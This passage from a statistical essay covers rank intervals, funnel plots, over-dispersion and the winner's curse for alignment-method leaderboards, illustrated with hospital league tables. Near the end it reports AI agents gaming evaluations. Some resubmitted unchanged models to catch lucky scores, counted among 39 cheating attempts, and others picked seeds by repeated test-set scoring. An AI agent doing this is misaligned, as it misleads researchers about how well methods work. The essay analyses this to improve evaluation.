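3. Do the same with the "worse" tests.
4. The best possible place is 1 plus the number of better rivals. The worst possible place is *M* minus the number of worse rivals.

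The shrinking limits in step 2 are Holm's correction for multiple tests. Without it, 19 independent tests at the 2.5% level would produce at least one false result 38% of the time. Holm's correction keeps that probability at or below 2.5% even when the tests are dependent, as they are here because all 19 involve the same method.

The interval can miss the true rank only if at least one test gives a false result. If the rivals counted as better or worse really are so, the method's true rank must fall within the limits set in step 4. Each side has at most a 2.5% chance of error, so the interval has at most a 5% chance of missing the true rank. Each rival that the tests can't distinguish from the method widens the interval by one place, so a lack of data makes the interval wider without raising that 5% limit.

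### Coverage for one method or for the whole table

The four steps give *marginal coverage*, which means that each method's interval has at least a 95% chance of containing its true rank:

P(true rank of method *j* is in interval *j*) ≥ 95%, for each *j*

In a table of 20 methods, this allows about one wrong interval on average. *Simultaneous coverage* is stricter, because it requires all the intervals to be right at once:

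P(every method's true rank is in its interval) ≥ 95%

Simultaneous coverage requires applying Holm's correction across all the one-sided tests in the table. With 20 methods there are 380 tests, so the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05 / 380, or 0.00013. For marginal coverage the limit is 0.0013, ten times higher.

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, point out that simultaneous intervals stay valid however a reader picks methods from the finished table, while marginal intervals do not. A team that decided to check its own method's rank before seeing the table can therefore use the marginal interval, but someone who looks up whichever method came first needs the simultaneous one. Most people read a ranking from the top, so they usually need the simultaneous interval.

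Mogstad and colleagues calculated both kinds of interval for some well-known rankings. For the 2018 PISA tables, which compare school students' test results across countries, both were fairly narrow, and only a few countries could have been in the top or bottom three. The ranking of the 50 most populous US commuting zones by mobility was also fairly clear. But when they included every commuting zone, they often couldn't tell whether a place had high or low mobility compared with the rest. Even the ranking of the largest zones became mostly uninformative when they used only families that had moved, which isolates the effect of a place better but leaves far less data.

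In an experiment in the Seattle area, researchers used one of these rankings to help low-income families move to "high upward-mobility" neighbourhoods, defined as those with estimates in the top third of the county. Mogstad and colleagues found that a neighbourhood may have been in that group only because of statistical noise. Similarly, a team that builds on the top few methods from a leaderboard risks choosing methods that ranked highly only because of noise.

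The R package *csranks* (RDocumentation, 2024) calculates these intervals. Neuhof and Benjamini warn that it assumes normal distributions and is not suited to small samples, so it is a poor choice for a table with three or five runs per method.

### Ties defeat the simulation

The bootstrap is a common alternative to these tests. It resamples the test items many times, recalculates the whole table each time, and takes the middle 95% of each method's ranks as that method's interval. It's easy to program and closely resembles the simulation for the fertility clinics, but it works badly when several methods are about equally good.

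Suppose all 20 methods in a table are equally good. One still comes last by chance. The bootstrap resamples the data that produced its low score, so the simulated scores cluster around that score and the method rarely ranks near the top. Its interval then covers only the lower ranks, which makes the method look poor. Pairwise tests instead check the differences between methods, and if none is significant, every method gets an interval from 1 to 20.

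Neuhof and Benjamini measured how much this matters by simulating tables of 10 or 30 models with known true scores. In some tables, they gave several models exactly equal true scores. A tied model's true rank is a set of places, such as fourth to sixth, and the interval has to contain all of them. The target coverage was 90%, 95% or 98%, and they averaged the results over all settings.

| Method | Coverage without ties | Coverage with ties |
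|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 98% | 66% |
| Pairwise tests with Holm's correction | 99.9% | 98% |

The bootstrap did worse in longer tables. With a coverage target of 95%, 200 scores per model and unrelated models, its intervals covered about 77% of tied ranks in tables of 10 models and about 57% in tables of 30.

The bootstrap fails even if the interval doesn't have to contain every tied place. Mogstad and colleagues give tied methods a single rank, the best place they share, and prove that the bootstrap's coverage of that rank falls towards zero as the number of tied methods grows. They say the 1996 simulation of Goldstein and Spiegelhalter also has this weakness. The intervals for clinics in the crowded middle of the fertility table were therefore probably too narrow, which strengthens the original conclusion that the ranks were unreliable.

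The tests are conservative and can give much wider intervals than necessary when there are no ties. In one setting with 30 models, ten scores per model and a 95% coverage target, their intervals spanned 37% of the possible range on average, while the bootstrap's spanned 15% and still reached 96% coverage. However, nobody knows in advance whether the methods in a real table are tied. Variants of one training recipe often perform almost equally well, so the tests are the safer choice for alignment methods.

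With plenty of data, the difference may be small. Neuhof and Benjamini also calculated intervals for 45 chatbots that each had more than 2,000 comparisons on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. About half of the intervals matched the "rank spread" that Arena publishes, and most of the others were wider. Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly first, but o3, in second place, could have been anywhere from second to seventh.

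### What counts as one observation

Every test in the procedure needs a standard error, and the standard error depends on what the analyst counts as one observation, or *unit*. In July 2026, Neuhof and Benjamini showed how much this choice affects the intervals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Their data came from 15 models. They used 100 questions per subject, each in 100 different wordings, which makes 570,000 answers per model. For any two models, the test statistic is

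t = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences between units / √*n*)

where *n* is the number of units. The average difference stays the same whatever the unit is. Only the standard deviation and *n* change.

| Unit | Number of units | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 570,000 | Each model has one possible place |
| Prompt wording, averaged over all questions | 100 | Almost as clear |
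| Subject, averaged over its questions and wordings | 57 | Intervals overlap, and three models could be fourth |

The intervals are wider for subjects than for wordings because models differ more in which subjects they are good at than in how they react to a change of wording. The smaller number of subjects isn't the cause, since the ranking stayed clear when Neuhof and Benjamini cut the number of wordings to 57, the same as the number of subjects.

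Intervals based on single answers describe the models' ranks on this exact set of questions and wordings, while those based on subjects describe ranks across the wider range of subjects from which these 57 are a sample. Within one subject, questions varied more than wordings did. The 15 models were almost indistinguishable in virology when questions were the unit.

A difference can also be real but too small to matter. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest an indifference margin, under which one model counts as better only if the tests show a lead of more than, say, 2 pp. With that margin, the intervals overlapped for all three units, including single answers.

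Each of the 15 models in the table is one fixed set of weights, so none of the units is a training run. A ranking of alignment methods has to use the run as its unit, because all the answers from one trained model are affected by the same random variation in its training. That leaves *n* at three or five per method instead of thousands. The resulting interval applies only to the base model in the table, and predicting a method's rank on a new model requires a different kind of interval.

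### A worked example with 20 methods

Li's comparison of training algorithms includes a table unusually well suited to this procedure. It covers DPO and 19 related methods, each run with five seeds on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. The task is GSM8K, so the scores measure skill at school mathematics rather than safety.

The data are also inconsistent. Li gives all 20 variants a non-zero spread, including the 12 whose final losses did not vary by seed. Identical models should have had identical scores, because the models always chose the most likely next word during testing. DPO's average of 49.76% and standard deviation of 2.27 pp here also match neither its results before the repair nor those after it. It is unclear which runs really varied by seed, so the numbers below illustrate the method and are not evidence about the variants.

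The first step, as in the previous section, is to pool the standard deviations of the 20 variants. Their squares add up to 133.1. Every variant has the same number of runs, so the pooled variance is the mean of these squares, 6.65. The pooled standard deviation is 2.58 pp, with 20 × 4 = 80 degrees of freedom.

The standard error of the difference between two five-run averages is 2.58 × √(2/5), or 1.63 pp.

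ORPO, a method that combines ordinary fine-tuning with learning from preferences, had the highest score, 53.89%. No other variant can therefore count as better, so ORPO's rank interval starts at 1. To find where the interval ends, we test whether each of the 19 other variants is worse than ORPO, starting with the one it leads by the most.

| Rival | ORPO's lead (pp) | Lead / 1.63 | One-sided p-value | Holm's limit | Worse? |
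|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 15.66 | 9.6 | below 0.0001 | 0.0013 | yes |
| AlphaPO | 12.21 | 7.5 | below 0.0001 | 0.0014 | yes |
| BetaDPO | 8.14 | 5.0 | below 0.0001 | 0.0015 | yes |
| RDPO | 7.10 | 4.4 | below 0.0001 | 0.0016 | yes |
| FocalPO | 6.85 | 4.2 | below 0.0001 | 0.0017 | yes |
| EXO | 6.37 | 3.9 | 0.0001 | 0.0018 | yes |
| APO | 5.82 | 3.6 | 0.0003 | 0.0019 | yes |
| ODPO | 5.52 | 3.4 | 0.0006 | 0.0021 | yes |
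| DPO | 4.13 | 2.5 | 0.0067 | 0.0023 | no |

The procedure stops at DPO, leaving undecided whether DPO and the ten variants between it and ORPO are better or worse than ORPO. It classes the other eight methods as worse, so ORPO's worst possible rank is 20 − 8 = 12, and its 95% interval is 1 to 12.

If each average had come from a single run, the standard error of a difference would rise to 2.58 × √2, or 3.65 pp. SimPO and AlphaPO would still count as worse, but BetaDPO's p-value would be 0.014, far above its limit of 0.0015. ORPO's interval would become 1 to 18. This calculation still understates the uncertainty, because it uses the standard deviation from the full table of 100 runs.

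The next table repeats the calculation for four of the variants.

| Variant | Place | Average (%) | One seed, marginal | Five seeds, marginal | Five seeds, simultaneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 1 | 53.89 | 1 to 18 | 1 to 12 | 1 to 14 |
| DPO | 12 | 49.76 | 1 to 19 | 1 to 18 | 1 to 18 |
| AlphaPO | 19 | 41.68 | 3 to 20 | 19 to 20 | 15 to 20 |
| SimPO | 20 | 38.23 | 14 to 20 | 20 | 19 to 20 |

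The extra seeds help most at the bottom of the table. With one seed, AlphaPO could rank third, but with five it is clearly one of the weakest variants. DPO could have almost any rank even with five seeds, because many variants have averages close to its average.

The simultaneous column is the right one for ORPO, because we singled it out only for coming first. With simultaneous coverage, 14 of the 20 variants could still be the best. Li reached a similar conclusion by testing each variant against DPO. Only SimPO differed significantly, and it was worse.

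Each method's marginal interval depends on its own set of tests, so the same comparison can affect two methods' intervals differently. AlphaPO leads SimPO by 3.45 pp, with a p-value of 0.019. This is the largest of the 19 p-values in SimPO's tests, so its limit is 0.025 and AlphaPO counts as better. In AlphaPO's tests it is the smallest, so its limit is 0.0013 and SimPO does not count as worse. SimPO's interval therefore contains only 20th place, while AlphaPO's still includes 20th place.

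All of this assumes that the variants have the same true spread, which the previous section gave reason to doubt. Welch's t-test drops that assumption and uses each variant's own standard deviation. With five seeds, it gives ORPO a marginal interval of 1 to 18, the same as the equal-variance calculation gave for one seed. Only SimPO and RDPO count as worse than ORPO. AlphaPO no longer does, although it is 12 pp behind, because its five scores are too scattered to estimate its average precisely. Five runs per method are enough for a reasonable interval only if pooling the variance estimates is justified.

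The choice of unit matters even more. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so five runs give 6,595 answers per variant. If we treated every answer as an independent observation, the standard error of a difference would drop from 1.63 to 0.87 pp, and ORPO's rank interval would shrink from 1–14 to 1–5. A leaderboard that calculated its intervals this way would place ORPO in the top quarter, which the variation between runs doesn't justify.

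## Funnel plots for methods with different numbers of runs

In the last example, every method had five runs, but in other tables the number of runs varies between methods. Chen and colleagues trained each idea from human researchers with three seeds, but their AI agents' entries probably had one run each. Single runs vary more than averages over several runs, so methods with few runs tend to take the top and bottom places in a mixed table. A *funnel plot* shows whether chance could explain a method's distance from a chosen value, given how many runs the method had.

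In *Funnel plots for comparing institutional performance* (2004), David Spiegelhalter, who co-wrote the studies of surgeons and fertility clinics, recommended these charts for comparing institutions. They resemble the control charts that factories use to check that a process is stable. In an earlier letter, *Funnel plots for institutional comparison*, he discussed a proposal to replace league tables with control charts and objected that the proposed charts obscured the actual event rates.

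### How the plot works

The vertical axis shows the score and the horizontal axis shows its precision. For hospitals, precision usually means the number of patients or expected deaths, and for alignment methods the equivalent is the number of runs. A horizontal line marks the *target value*, which is the score to compare every method with. The *control limits* are curves above and below that line:

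control limits = target ± z × standard deviation / √runs

The standard deviation is the spread between runs of one method, and z sets how strict the limits are. A method whose true score equals the target falls outside the limits 5% of the time if z is 1.96, and 0.2% of the time if z is 3.09. HQIP's *Detection and management of outliers for National Clinical Audits* (2017), guidance for audits of English healthcare, calls a result more than two standard deviations from the target an "alert" and one more than three away an "alarm".

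With a standard deviation of 2.6 pp, roughly the pooled value for Li's 20 variants, the limits are as follows.

| Runs | 95% limits (pp from target) | 99.8% limits (pp from target) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±5.1 | ±8.0 |
| 3 | ±2.9 | ±4.6 |
| 5 | ±2.3 | ±3.6 |

A method that scores 4 pp above the target would fall inside both pairs of limits with one run, between the inner and outer limits with three runs, and outside both pairs with five.

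The plot shows whether each method differs from the target. It does not rank the methods, because it does not compare them with each other. Two methods above the upper limit may be equally good, or one may be far better.

NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework* shows how much the two kinds of answer can differ. NHS England publishes league tables of trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals and other health services, and sorts the trusts into performance groups. In the second quarter of 2025/26, 38 trusts changed group, six of them because of a financial rule. Of the other 32, only eight had a change in score outside the limits of a funnel plot. Another nine trusts had a significant change in score but stayed in the same group.

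Checking many methods against the limits also produces false alarms. If 20 methods all had a true score equal to the target, an average of one would fall outside the 95% limits, and there would be a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. With 99.8% limits, that chance is 4%. In *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012) criticise the American rating system HealthGrades for using 90% limits, which would flag 10% of hospitals even if all were equal. HealthGrades flagged 20% to 30%, so a third to a half of those flagged were probably false positives.

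### The choice of target

A target can come from outside the table, such as an agreed standard, or from the table itself, such as the average of all entries. For alignment methods, the obvious candidates are the untrained model's score, an established method's score and the average score. The next table applies each to Li's comparison of DPO with 19 related methods. Li reports that the untrained model scored 31.16% on the same maths test.

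| Target | Value (%) | Outside 95% limits | Outside 99.8% limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 31.16 | 20 above, 0 below | 20 above, 0 below |
| DPO, treated as exact | 49.76 | 5 above, 5 below | 2 above, 3 below |
| DPO, allowing for its own error | 49.76 | 2 above, 3 below | 0 above, 2 below |
| Average of all 20 variants | 49.11 | 6 above, 4 below | 2 above, 2 below |

All 20 variants clearly improve on the untrained model, so a paper that used only this target could report 20 successes. The choice of target matters much more when deciding whether a new variant is worth adopting.

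DPO needs two rows because the ordinary formula treats the target as known exactly, but DPO's score is an estimate from five runs. Also allowing for the error in that score widens the 95% limits from ±2.3 to ±3.2 pp. With the narrower limits, five variants would be counted as better than DPO instead of two.

ORPO and DPOP lie above the 99.8% limit around the average, yet Li found that no variant was significantly better than DPO after correcting for 19 comparisons. These results are compatible because the funnel plot compares ORPO and DPOP with the average, while Li compared them with DPO. ORPO leads the average by 4.8 pp but DPO by only 4.1 pp, because two very weak variants, SimPO and AlphaPO, pull the average down. The average also has little error because it comes from 100 runs, while DPO's score comes from five. ORPO therefore leads the average by 4.1 standard errors but DPO by only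 2.5. In Li's test against DPO, ORPO's p-value was 0.013, above the corrected threshold of 0.0026.

ORPO is therefore better than the typical variant in this table, but the data do not show that a team already using DPO should switch.

An average also depends on which entries are in the table. Without SimPO and AlphaPO, the average would be 50.1%, and the number of variants above the upper 95% limit would fall from six to three. A few very weak entries on a leaderboard make all the others look better against its average. Each method also contributes to the average it is compared with. The appendix to the HQIP guidance suggests comparing each hospital with the average of the others, which makes little difference in a long table but can matter in a short one. For ORPO, this change lowers the target by a quarter of a point.

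### Short funnels and uncertain limits

Funnel plots work best when precision varies a lot. The fertility clinics in the 1998 study included one with 82 treatments and another with 1,453, so the limits for the larger clinic would be less than a quarter as wide as those for the smaller one. Alignment methods usually have between one and five runs, and the limits for five runs are still 45% as wide as those for one. The points form a few short columns, so a table of limits like the one above is about as useful as a chart.

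The accuracy of the limits also depends on the estimated standard deviation. If all variants share the same spread, the runs in Li's table place the true standard deviation between about 2.3 and 3.1 pp. As the standard deviation increases across that range, the number of variants outside the 95% limits around the average falls from eleven to eight.

Most tables have far fewer runs, so z has to be larger, especially for the outer limits. For 99.8% limits, z rises from 3.09 to 4.14 when the spread is pooled from 15 runs across five methods. It rises to 22 when the only estimate of the spread comes from three runs of one method, which makes the limits too wide to be useful.

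The formula can also give impossible limits for scores close to 0% or 100%, such as a lower limit of −2% for an attack success rate of 1%. Spiegelhalter and colleagues recommend transforming such scores so that their distribution is roughly symmetric, calculating the limits on the new scale and converting them back for the chart.

### More spread than chance allows

Ten of the 20 variants fall outside the 95% limits around the average. If all 20 had the same true score, about one would. This is *over-dispersion*, where the variants' scores are more spread out than the estimated noise can explain.

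To measure it, Spiegelhalter and colleagues first express each entry's distance from the target in standard errors:

d = (score − target) / (standard deviation / √runs)

The average of the squared distances is the over-dispersion factor, φ:

φ = sum of d² / number of entries

φ should be close to 1 if there is only noise. For Li's variants it is 10.8, but most of that comes from SimPO and AlphaPO. Extreme entries inflate φ, which widens the limits and can hide those same entries. Spiegelhalter and colleagues therefore *Winsorise* the distances first, replacing the most extreme 10% at each end with a less extreme value. Here, the top two variants get the distance of the third from the top, and the bottom two get that of the third from the bottom. This reduces φ to 4.5.

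There are two ways to widen the limits. The *multiplicative* correction assumes that the estimate of noise is too small by the same factor for every entry:

limits = target ± z × √φ × standard deviation / √runs

The *additive* correction assumes that true scores differ between entries, with a standard deviation of τ around the target:

limits = target ± z × √(standard deviation² / runs + τ²)

When all *M* entries have the same number of runs, the estimate of τ² is

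τ² = (standard deviation² / runs) × (sum of d² − (*M* − 1)) / (*M* − 1)

For the 20 variants, this gives τ² = 1.35 × (89.9 − 19) / 19 = 5.0, so τ is 2.2 pp. The next table shows the 95% limits under each assumption, in percentage points from the target.

| Runs | No correction | Multiplicative | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±5.1 | ±10.8 | ±6.7 |
| 3 | ±2.9 | ±6.2 | ±5.3 |
| 5 | ±2.3 | ±4.8 | ±5.0 |
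| 10 | ±1.6 | ±3.4 | ±4.7 |
| 100 | ±0.5 | ±1.1 | ±4.4 |

With five runs, the two corrections give nearly the same limits. ORPO moves just inside them, and only SimPO and AlphaPO remain outside. Without Winsorising, the multiplicative limits would be ±7.5 pp and AlphaPO would be inside too.

The corrections disagree for other numbers of runs. A new variant that scored 8 pp above the average in a single run would be outside the additive limits but well inside the multiplicative ones. One that scored 4 pp above the average over ten runs would be outside the multiplicative limits but inside the additive ones. Multiplicative limits keep narrowing as the number of runs increases, while additive limits never get closer to the target than z × τ. Li's data can't show which correction fits better, because every variant has five runs. A table with varied numbers of runs is needed to check whether the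 spread between entries keeps shrinking with more runs.

### What happened with English hospitals

English hospital regulators had to choose between these corrections, and the choice determined which trusts they flagged. Spiegelhalter and colleagues plotted deaths after emergency admission for 168 trusts in the third quarter of 2006. The multiplicative correction doubled the width of the funnel and put Mid Staffordshire, later the subject of a public inquiry, inside the 99.8% limits, while the additive correction left it outside. The additive limits were narrower for a trust of its size, as they are in the table above for methods with one or three runs.

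In October 2011 the health service began to publish a regular measure of hospital deaths, which divides the number of deaths at each trust by the number expected for similar patients. *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2011) gave two sets of limits, uncorrected 99.8% limits and 95% limits corrected for over-dispersion. *Stafford Hospital*, an article in the statistics magazine Significance, compares them on the same data, published in 2012. The uncorrected limits flagged 34 trusts for high mortality, and the corrected limits flagged 10. According to HSCIC's *Indicator Specification* (2015), the official description of the measure, trusts have been classified only by the additive over-dispersion limits since January 2012.

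The article in Significance notes that by using the wider limits, the health service accepts that death rates will differ between trusts even for similar patients. The author also doubted that a system flagging more than a handful of trusts would have much credibility within the service, which is a practical rather than statistical reason for the wider limits.

In the latest figures, from *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2026), 11 of 118 trusts were above the expected range, 99 were within it and 8 were below. Five of the 11 had also been above it a year earlier. According to the accompanying notes, a high result is a "smoke alarm" that calls for investigation, and a result within the range does not show that care is good.

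*Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’* (Termorshuizen, Brinkman and colleagues, 2026) supports that warning. The researchers analysed about 760,000 admissions to 88 Dutch intensive care units over 11 years. They kept only the years in which a unit was inside the 95% limits, then compared similar patients in randomly chosen pairs of units. The odds of death were typically 13% higher in the worse unit. Some units stayed in the upper part of the funnel year after year, which is a notable pattern even though they did not cross the widest limits.

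### What extra spread means for alignment methods

Over-dispersion in a table of methods has at least three possible causes, and each calls for a different response.

The methods may really differ. SimPO almost certainly differs from the others on this model, since it also came last by a wide margin in the repaired runs.

The variants may also have been tuned unequally. Li trained each one with its published default settings, and some defaults probably suit this model and dataset better than others. Li thinks tuning alone is unlikely to make any variant beat DPO, but did not tune the variants separately to check. Giving every method the same tuning budget would remove much of this difference.

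Third, the estimate of noise may be too small. If the five runs of each variant were independent, the standard deviation between runs would have to be 5.5 pp, not 2.6, to account for the Winsorised spread. That is more than Li reports for any single variant. But the 12 variants whose final losses did not vary by seed may in effect have had only one run each. Averaging their runs would then remove no noise, and a standard deviation of 2.5 pp would be enough to account for the spread. Noise could therefore explain most of the differences in the table, though it is very unlikely to explain SimPO's. Retraining a few of the middle variants with properly varied data orders would settle the question more easily than any further analysis.

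The hospital corrections suit a regulator who wants to find a few unusual trusts and accepts ordinary differences between the rest. People who rank alignment methods are looking for those ordinary differences. Under additive limits, a real advantage of 3 pp would count as background variation, however many runs confirmed it. Widening the limits makes sense when the noise estimate is too small, but not when it would hide real differences between methods. Termorshuizen and colleagues similarly point out that limits that allow for over-dispersion no longer work as a plain test of whether a unit differs from the target.

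### The funnel plot for missing studies

Meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, uses a different chart with the same name. *Recommendations for examining and interpreting funnel plot asymmetry in meta-analyses* defines it as a scatter plot of studies' estimated effects against their size or precision. The studies all test the same treatment. Small studies should scatter widely on both sides of the average and large ones should lie close to it, which gives the funnel shape. If researchers leave small studies with disappointing results unpublished, one side of the wide end will have few points.

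In a funnel plot for an alignment method, each point would be one paper's estimate of the method's gain over a standard method such as DPO. Suppose the true gain is 1 pp, the standard deviation between runs is 2.6 pp, and researchers publish only when the new method scores higher. The published gains would average 3.3 pp among papers with one run per method and 1.7 pp among papers with five. The points for single-run papers would be visibly to one side of the others, and readers would have reason to distrust those gains.

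Such a pattern could have other causes. Cochrane, an organisation that produces reviews of medical evidence, warns in its handbook against equating a lopsided funnel with publication bias. Its training slides list other possible causes, including poor methods in small studies, real differences in effect between small and large studies, and chance. Real differences are a serious possibility with alignment methods. Single runs are most common for large models, because repeats cost more, and a method may work better or worse on a large model than on a small one.

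The bigger obstacle is that few papers report repeated runs. If almost every published gain comes from one run, the points all have about the same precision, and there are no more precise results to compare them with. A the plot would look the same whether every team had published its best seed or every team had reported its only run and the true effect was larger. Plotting gains against the number of test items would not help, because testing a single run on 10,000 questions would place it at the precise end of the plot without reducing the variation from its seed.

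## Why the first-placed method looks better than it is

Reading only the top line of a table tends to give too high an estimate of the best method's performance, much as publishing only favourable results makes the published average too high. A method usually reaches first place through both merit and luck. The luck usually doesn't repeat when someone runs the method again, so the second score tends to be lower. This upward bias in the winner's score is called the *winner's curse*. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes it for decisions that rank alternatives by estimated value.

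### The size of the bias

Suppose a table contains *k* equally good methods with one run each. Every score is the same true value plus a random error from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The errors average zero, but the ranking puts the largest one at the top. The average size of that largest error, in units of σ, is

E(k) = ∫ x × k × φ(x) × Φ(x)^(k−1) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the probability that a single error is below x. Any of the *k* errors can be the largest, and the other *k* − 1 then have to be below it. The integral has no simple solution for large *k*, but Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a close approximation:

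E(k) ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln k) + 0.942)^4

This gives 1.87 for 20 methods and 2.65 for 150. In the earlier example, a seed effect of 4 pp and measurement noise of 3 pp gave a total σ of 5 pp. With that σ, the top scorer among 20 equally good methods would score 9.3 pp above its true value on average, and the top scorer among 150 would score 13.2 pp above.

The review *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) explains that the usual 95% confidence interval has the right coverage for a method chosen in advance but not for one chosen because it scored highest. If 20 methods are equally good, the interval covers the winner's true value only if the largest error is below 1.96σ, which happens with probability 0.975^20, or 60%. For 150 methods, the probability is 2%.

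### Real differences and repeated runs

Luck matters less when one method is clearly the best. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice between three alternatives with equally spaced true values. When the true values were equal, the winner's estimate was too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. This bias fell to 0.54 when neighbouring values were one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 when they were three apart, at which point the best alternative won 98% of the time. The bias figures are from their 2007 correction, because the original ones were too low.

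For a longer table, suppose the methods' true scores also follow a bell curve, with standard deviation τ, and each method has *n* runs. The observed averages then have a variance of τ² + σ²/*n*, and the winner is on average E(k) of the resulting standard deviations above the mean. The noise accounts for a share (σ²/*n*) / (τ² + σ²/*n*) of that distance, so

average bias of the winner = E(k) × (σ²/*n*) / √(τ² + σ²/*n*)

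The next table gives this bias in percentage points for σ = 5 pp.

| Spread of true scores, τ (pp) | 20 methods, one run | 20 methods, five runs | 150 methods, one run | 150 methods, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.3 | 4.2 | 13.2 | 5.9 |
| 2.5 | 8.4 | 2.8 | 11.8 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 1.7 | 9.4 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 4.2 | 0.9 | 5.9 | 1.3 |

More runs reduce the bias but cannot guarantee that it is negligible, because that depends on how far apart the leading methods are compared with the noise. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) point out in *Inference on Winners* that the gaps between the best options can be smaller than the standard errors, however small those are.

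### Searches by AI agents

In their August 2026 study of automated alignment research, Chen and colleagues compare their AI agents with human researchers. In that comparison, they acknowledge that the top score for each failure is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. This bias favours the agents. The humans supplied 30 ideas for seven failures, or about four per failure, with three seeds for each idea. If all methods were equally good, the best of four three-seed averages would be about 0.6σ too high, compared with 2.65σ for the best of 150 single runs.

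The true bias is probably smaller, because the agents' methods were not all equally good. The top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark for all ten failures. That benchmark was not used in the ranking, so lucky scores in the ranking cannot explain the result.

Luck may explain more of the winner's lead over other trained models. Chen and colleagues took four methods ranked at different positions on two leaderboards and tested them with Petri, an automated audit in which an AI model tries to provoke the unwanted behaviour. Petri scores models from 1 to 10, and lower scores are safer.

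| Model | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The winning deception method did no better than the one from the middle of the table. Its lead may have come mostly from luck, but the method could also have learned something specific to the benchmarks, or Petri might miss small improvements. Chen and colleagues treat this result as an open question because they audited only four methods per failure.

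Some agents selected on noise directly by resubmitting an unchanged model, which accounted for 26 of the 39 cheating attempts mentioned earlier. One lucky re-run of an already effective method reached the top three on its leaderboard. No other kind of flagged attempt did, and none of the 39 became a reported method. If measurement noise has a standard deviation of 3 pp, the best of five evaluations of one unchanged model will be 3.5 pp too high on average.

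A search can also select on noise without repeating any entry exactly. In the sycophancy search, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and in the power-seeking search, 95% used preference optimisation, mostly DPO. Many entries were probably close to equal in quality, and each small change to a method gives it another chance at a lucky score, even under a rule against re-runs.

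In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) also saw agents choose among seeds. The agents had to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. Their score was the share of the performance gap they recovered, where 0 means no improvement on the weak model and 1 means matching a strong model trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers reached 0.23 after a week of tuning known methods, while nine agents reached 0.97 in five days.

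The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. In the extreme case, an agent tried many seeds, kept the model with the best test score, and used it to train the next generation of models. Wen and colleagues concluded that their test set had in effect become a validation set, meaning data used to choose between models. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, such as about ten over hundreds of hours.

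Suppose an agent tries ten seeds of one method, with the same 4 pp seed effect and 3 pp of measurement noise. The expected best score is 7.7 pp above the method's true average. Of this, 2.8 pp is measurement noise, which disappears when the same model is evaluated on a new test. The other 4.9 pp is a real advantage of those particular weights, but it disappears when someone retrains the method with another seed.

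### Retraining the winner

The most direct remedy is to retrain the winner with new seeds and test it on questions not used in the search. The team fixes the recipe and the number of runs beforehand, then reports the average of the new runs, whatever it is. That average must exclude the original winning score. If that score was 9.3 pp too high, including it with five new runs would make the average 1.6 pp too high.

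If each run takes half an hour, a search through 150 methods takes about 75 GPU-hours, and five new runs of the winner add only 2.5.

Retraining also makes it reasonable to search widely with single runs. Suppose σ and τ are both 5 pp and a team can do 100 runs. The winner's true score will be about 8.9 pp above the average method if the team tries 100 methods once each, and about 8.5 pp above it if the team tries 20 methods five times each. The wider search finds a slightly better method, but the winner's measured score is 8.9 pp too high, compared with 1.7 pp in the narrower search.

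A team that cannot retrain can still use separate data for choosing a method and for reporting its score. Chen and colleagues ranked methods on one set of benchmarks, used a hidden benchmark to choose among the leaders, and then tested the chosen method with Petri. Choosing the best of three on the hidden benchmark biases that score too, by up to 0.85σ. This procedure removes the bias from lucky test questions, but if the final test uses the same trained model, the score may still reflect a lucky seed.

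Wen and colleagues likewise recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely held-out datasets. Their best method also worked on mathematics and coding, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When they tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's production training, the score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. That test also used a different model and different data, so it doesn't show how much of the original score was luck.

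Analysts who cannot collect new data can split the data they have, but this makes their choice less reliable. Andrews and colleagues simulated a job-training trial at 13 US sites. Using half the data to choose a site and half to evaluate it reduced the average benefit of the chosen site by $514, or 26%. AI researchers can usually avoid this loss by using all their data to choose a method and then training that method again to evaluate it.

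### Intervals that allow for selection

Andrews and colleagues also show how to correct the winner's score without new data. Their *conditional* method uses the fact that the winner's score must be at least as high as the runner-up's. Given that a method won, its score follows a bell curve with everything below the runner-up's score cut off. If the winner scored *x*, the runner-up scored *r* and the standard error is *s*, then for any possible true value μ

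P(winner scores at least *x*, given that it won) = (1 − Φ((*x* − μ)/*s*)) / (1 − Φ((*r* − μ)/*s*))

The corrected estimate is the μ that makes this probability 50%. It is equally likely to be too high or too low. The ends of the 95% interval are the values of μ that make the probability 2.5% and 97.5%.

In Li's comparison of 20 DPO variants, ORPO came first with 53.89% and DPOP second with 53.62%. This gap of 0.27 percentage points is smaller than the pooled standard error of a five-run average, which is 1.15 points. The calculation treats that standard error as exact.

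| Method | Estimate for ORPO (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 53.9 | 51.6 to 56.2 |
| Conditional | 50.7 | 35.6 to 55.7 |
| Projection | 53.9 | 50.4 to 57.4 |
| Hybrid | 50.8 | 49.7 to 55.7 |

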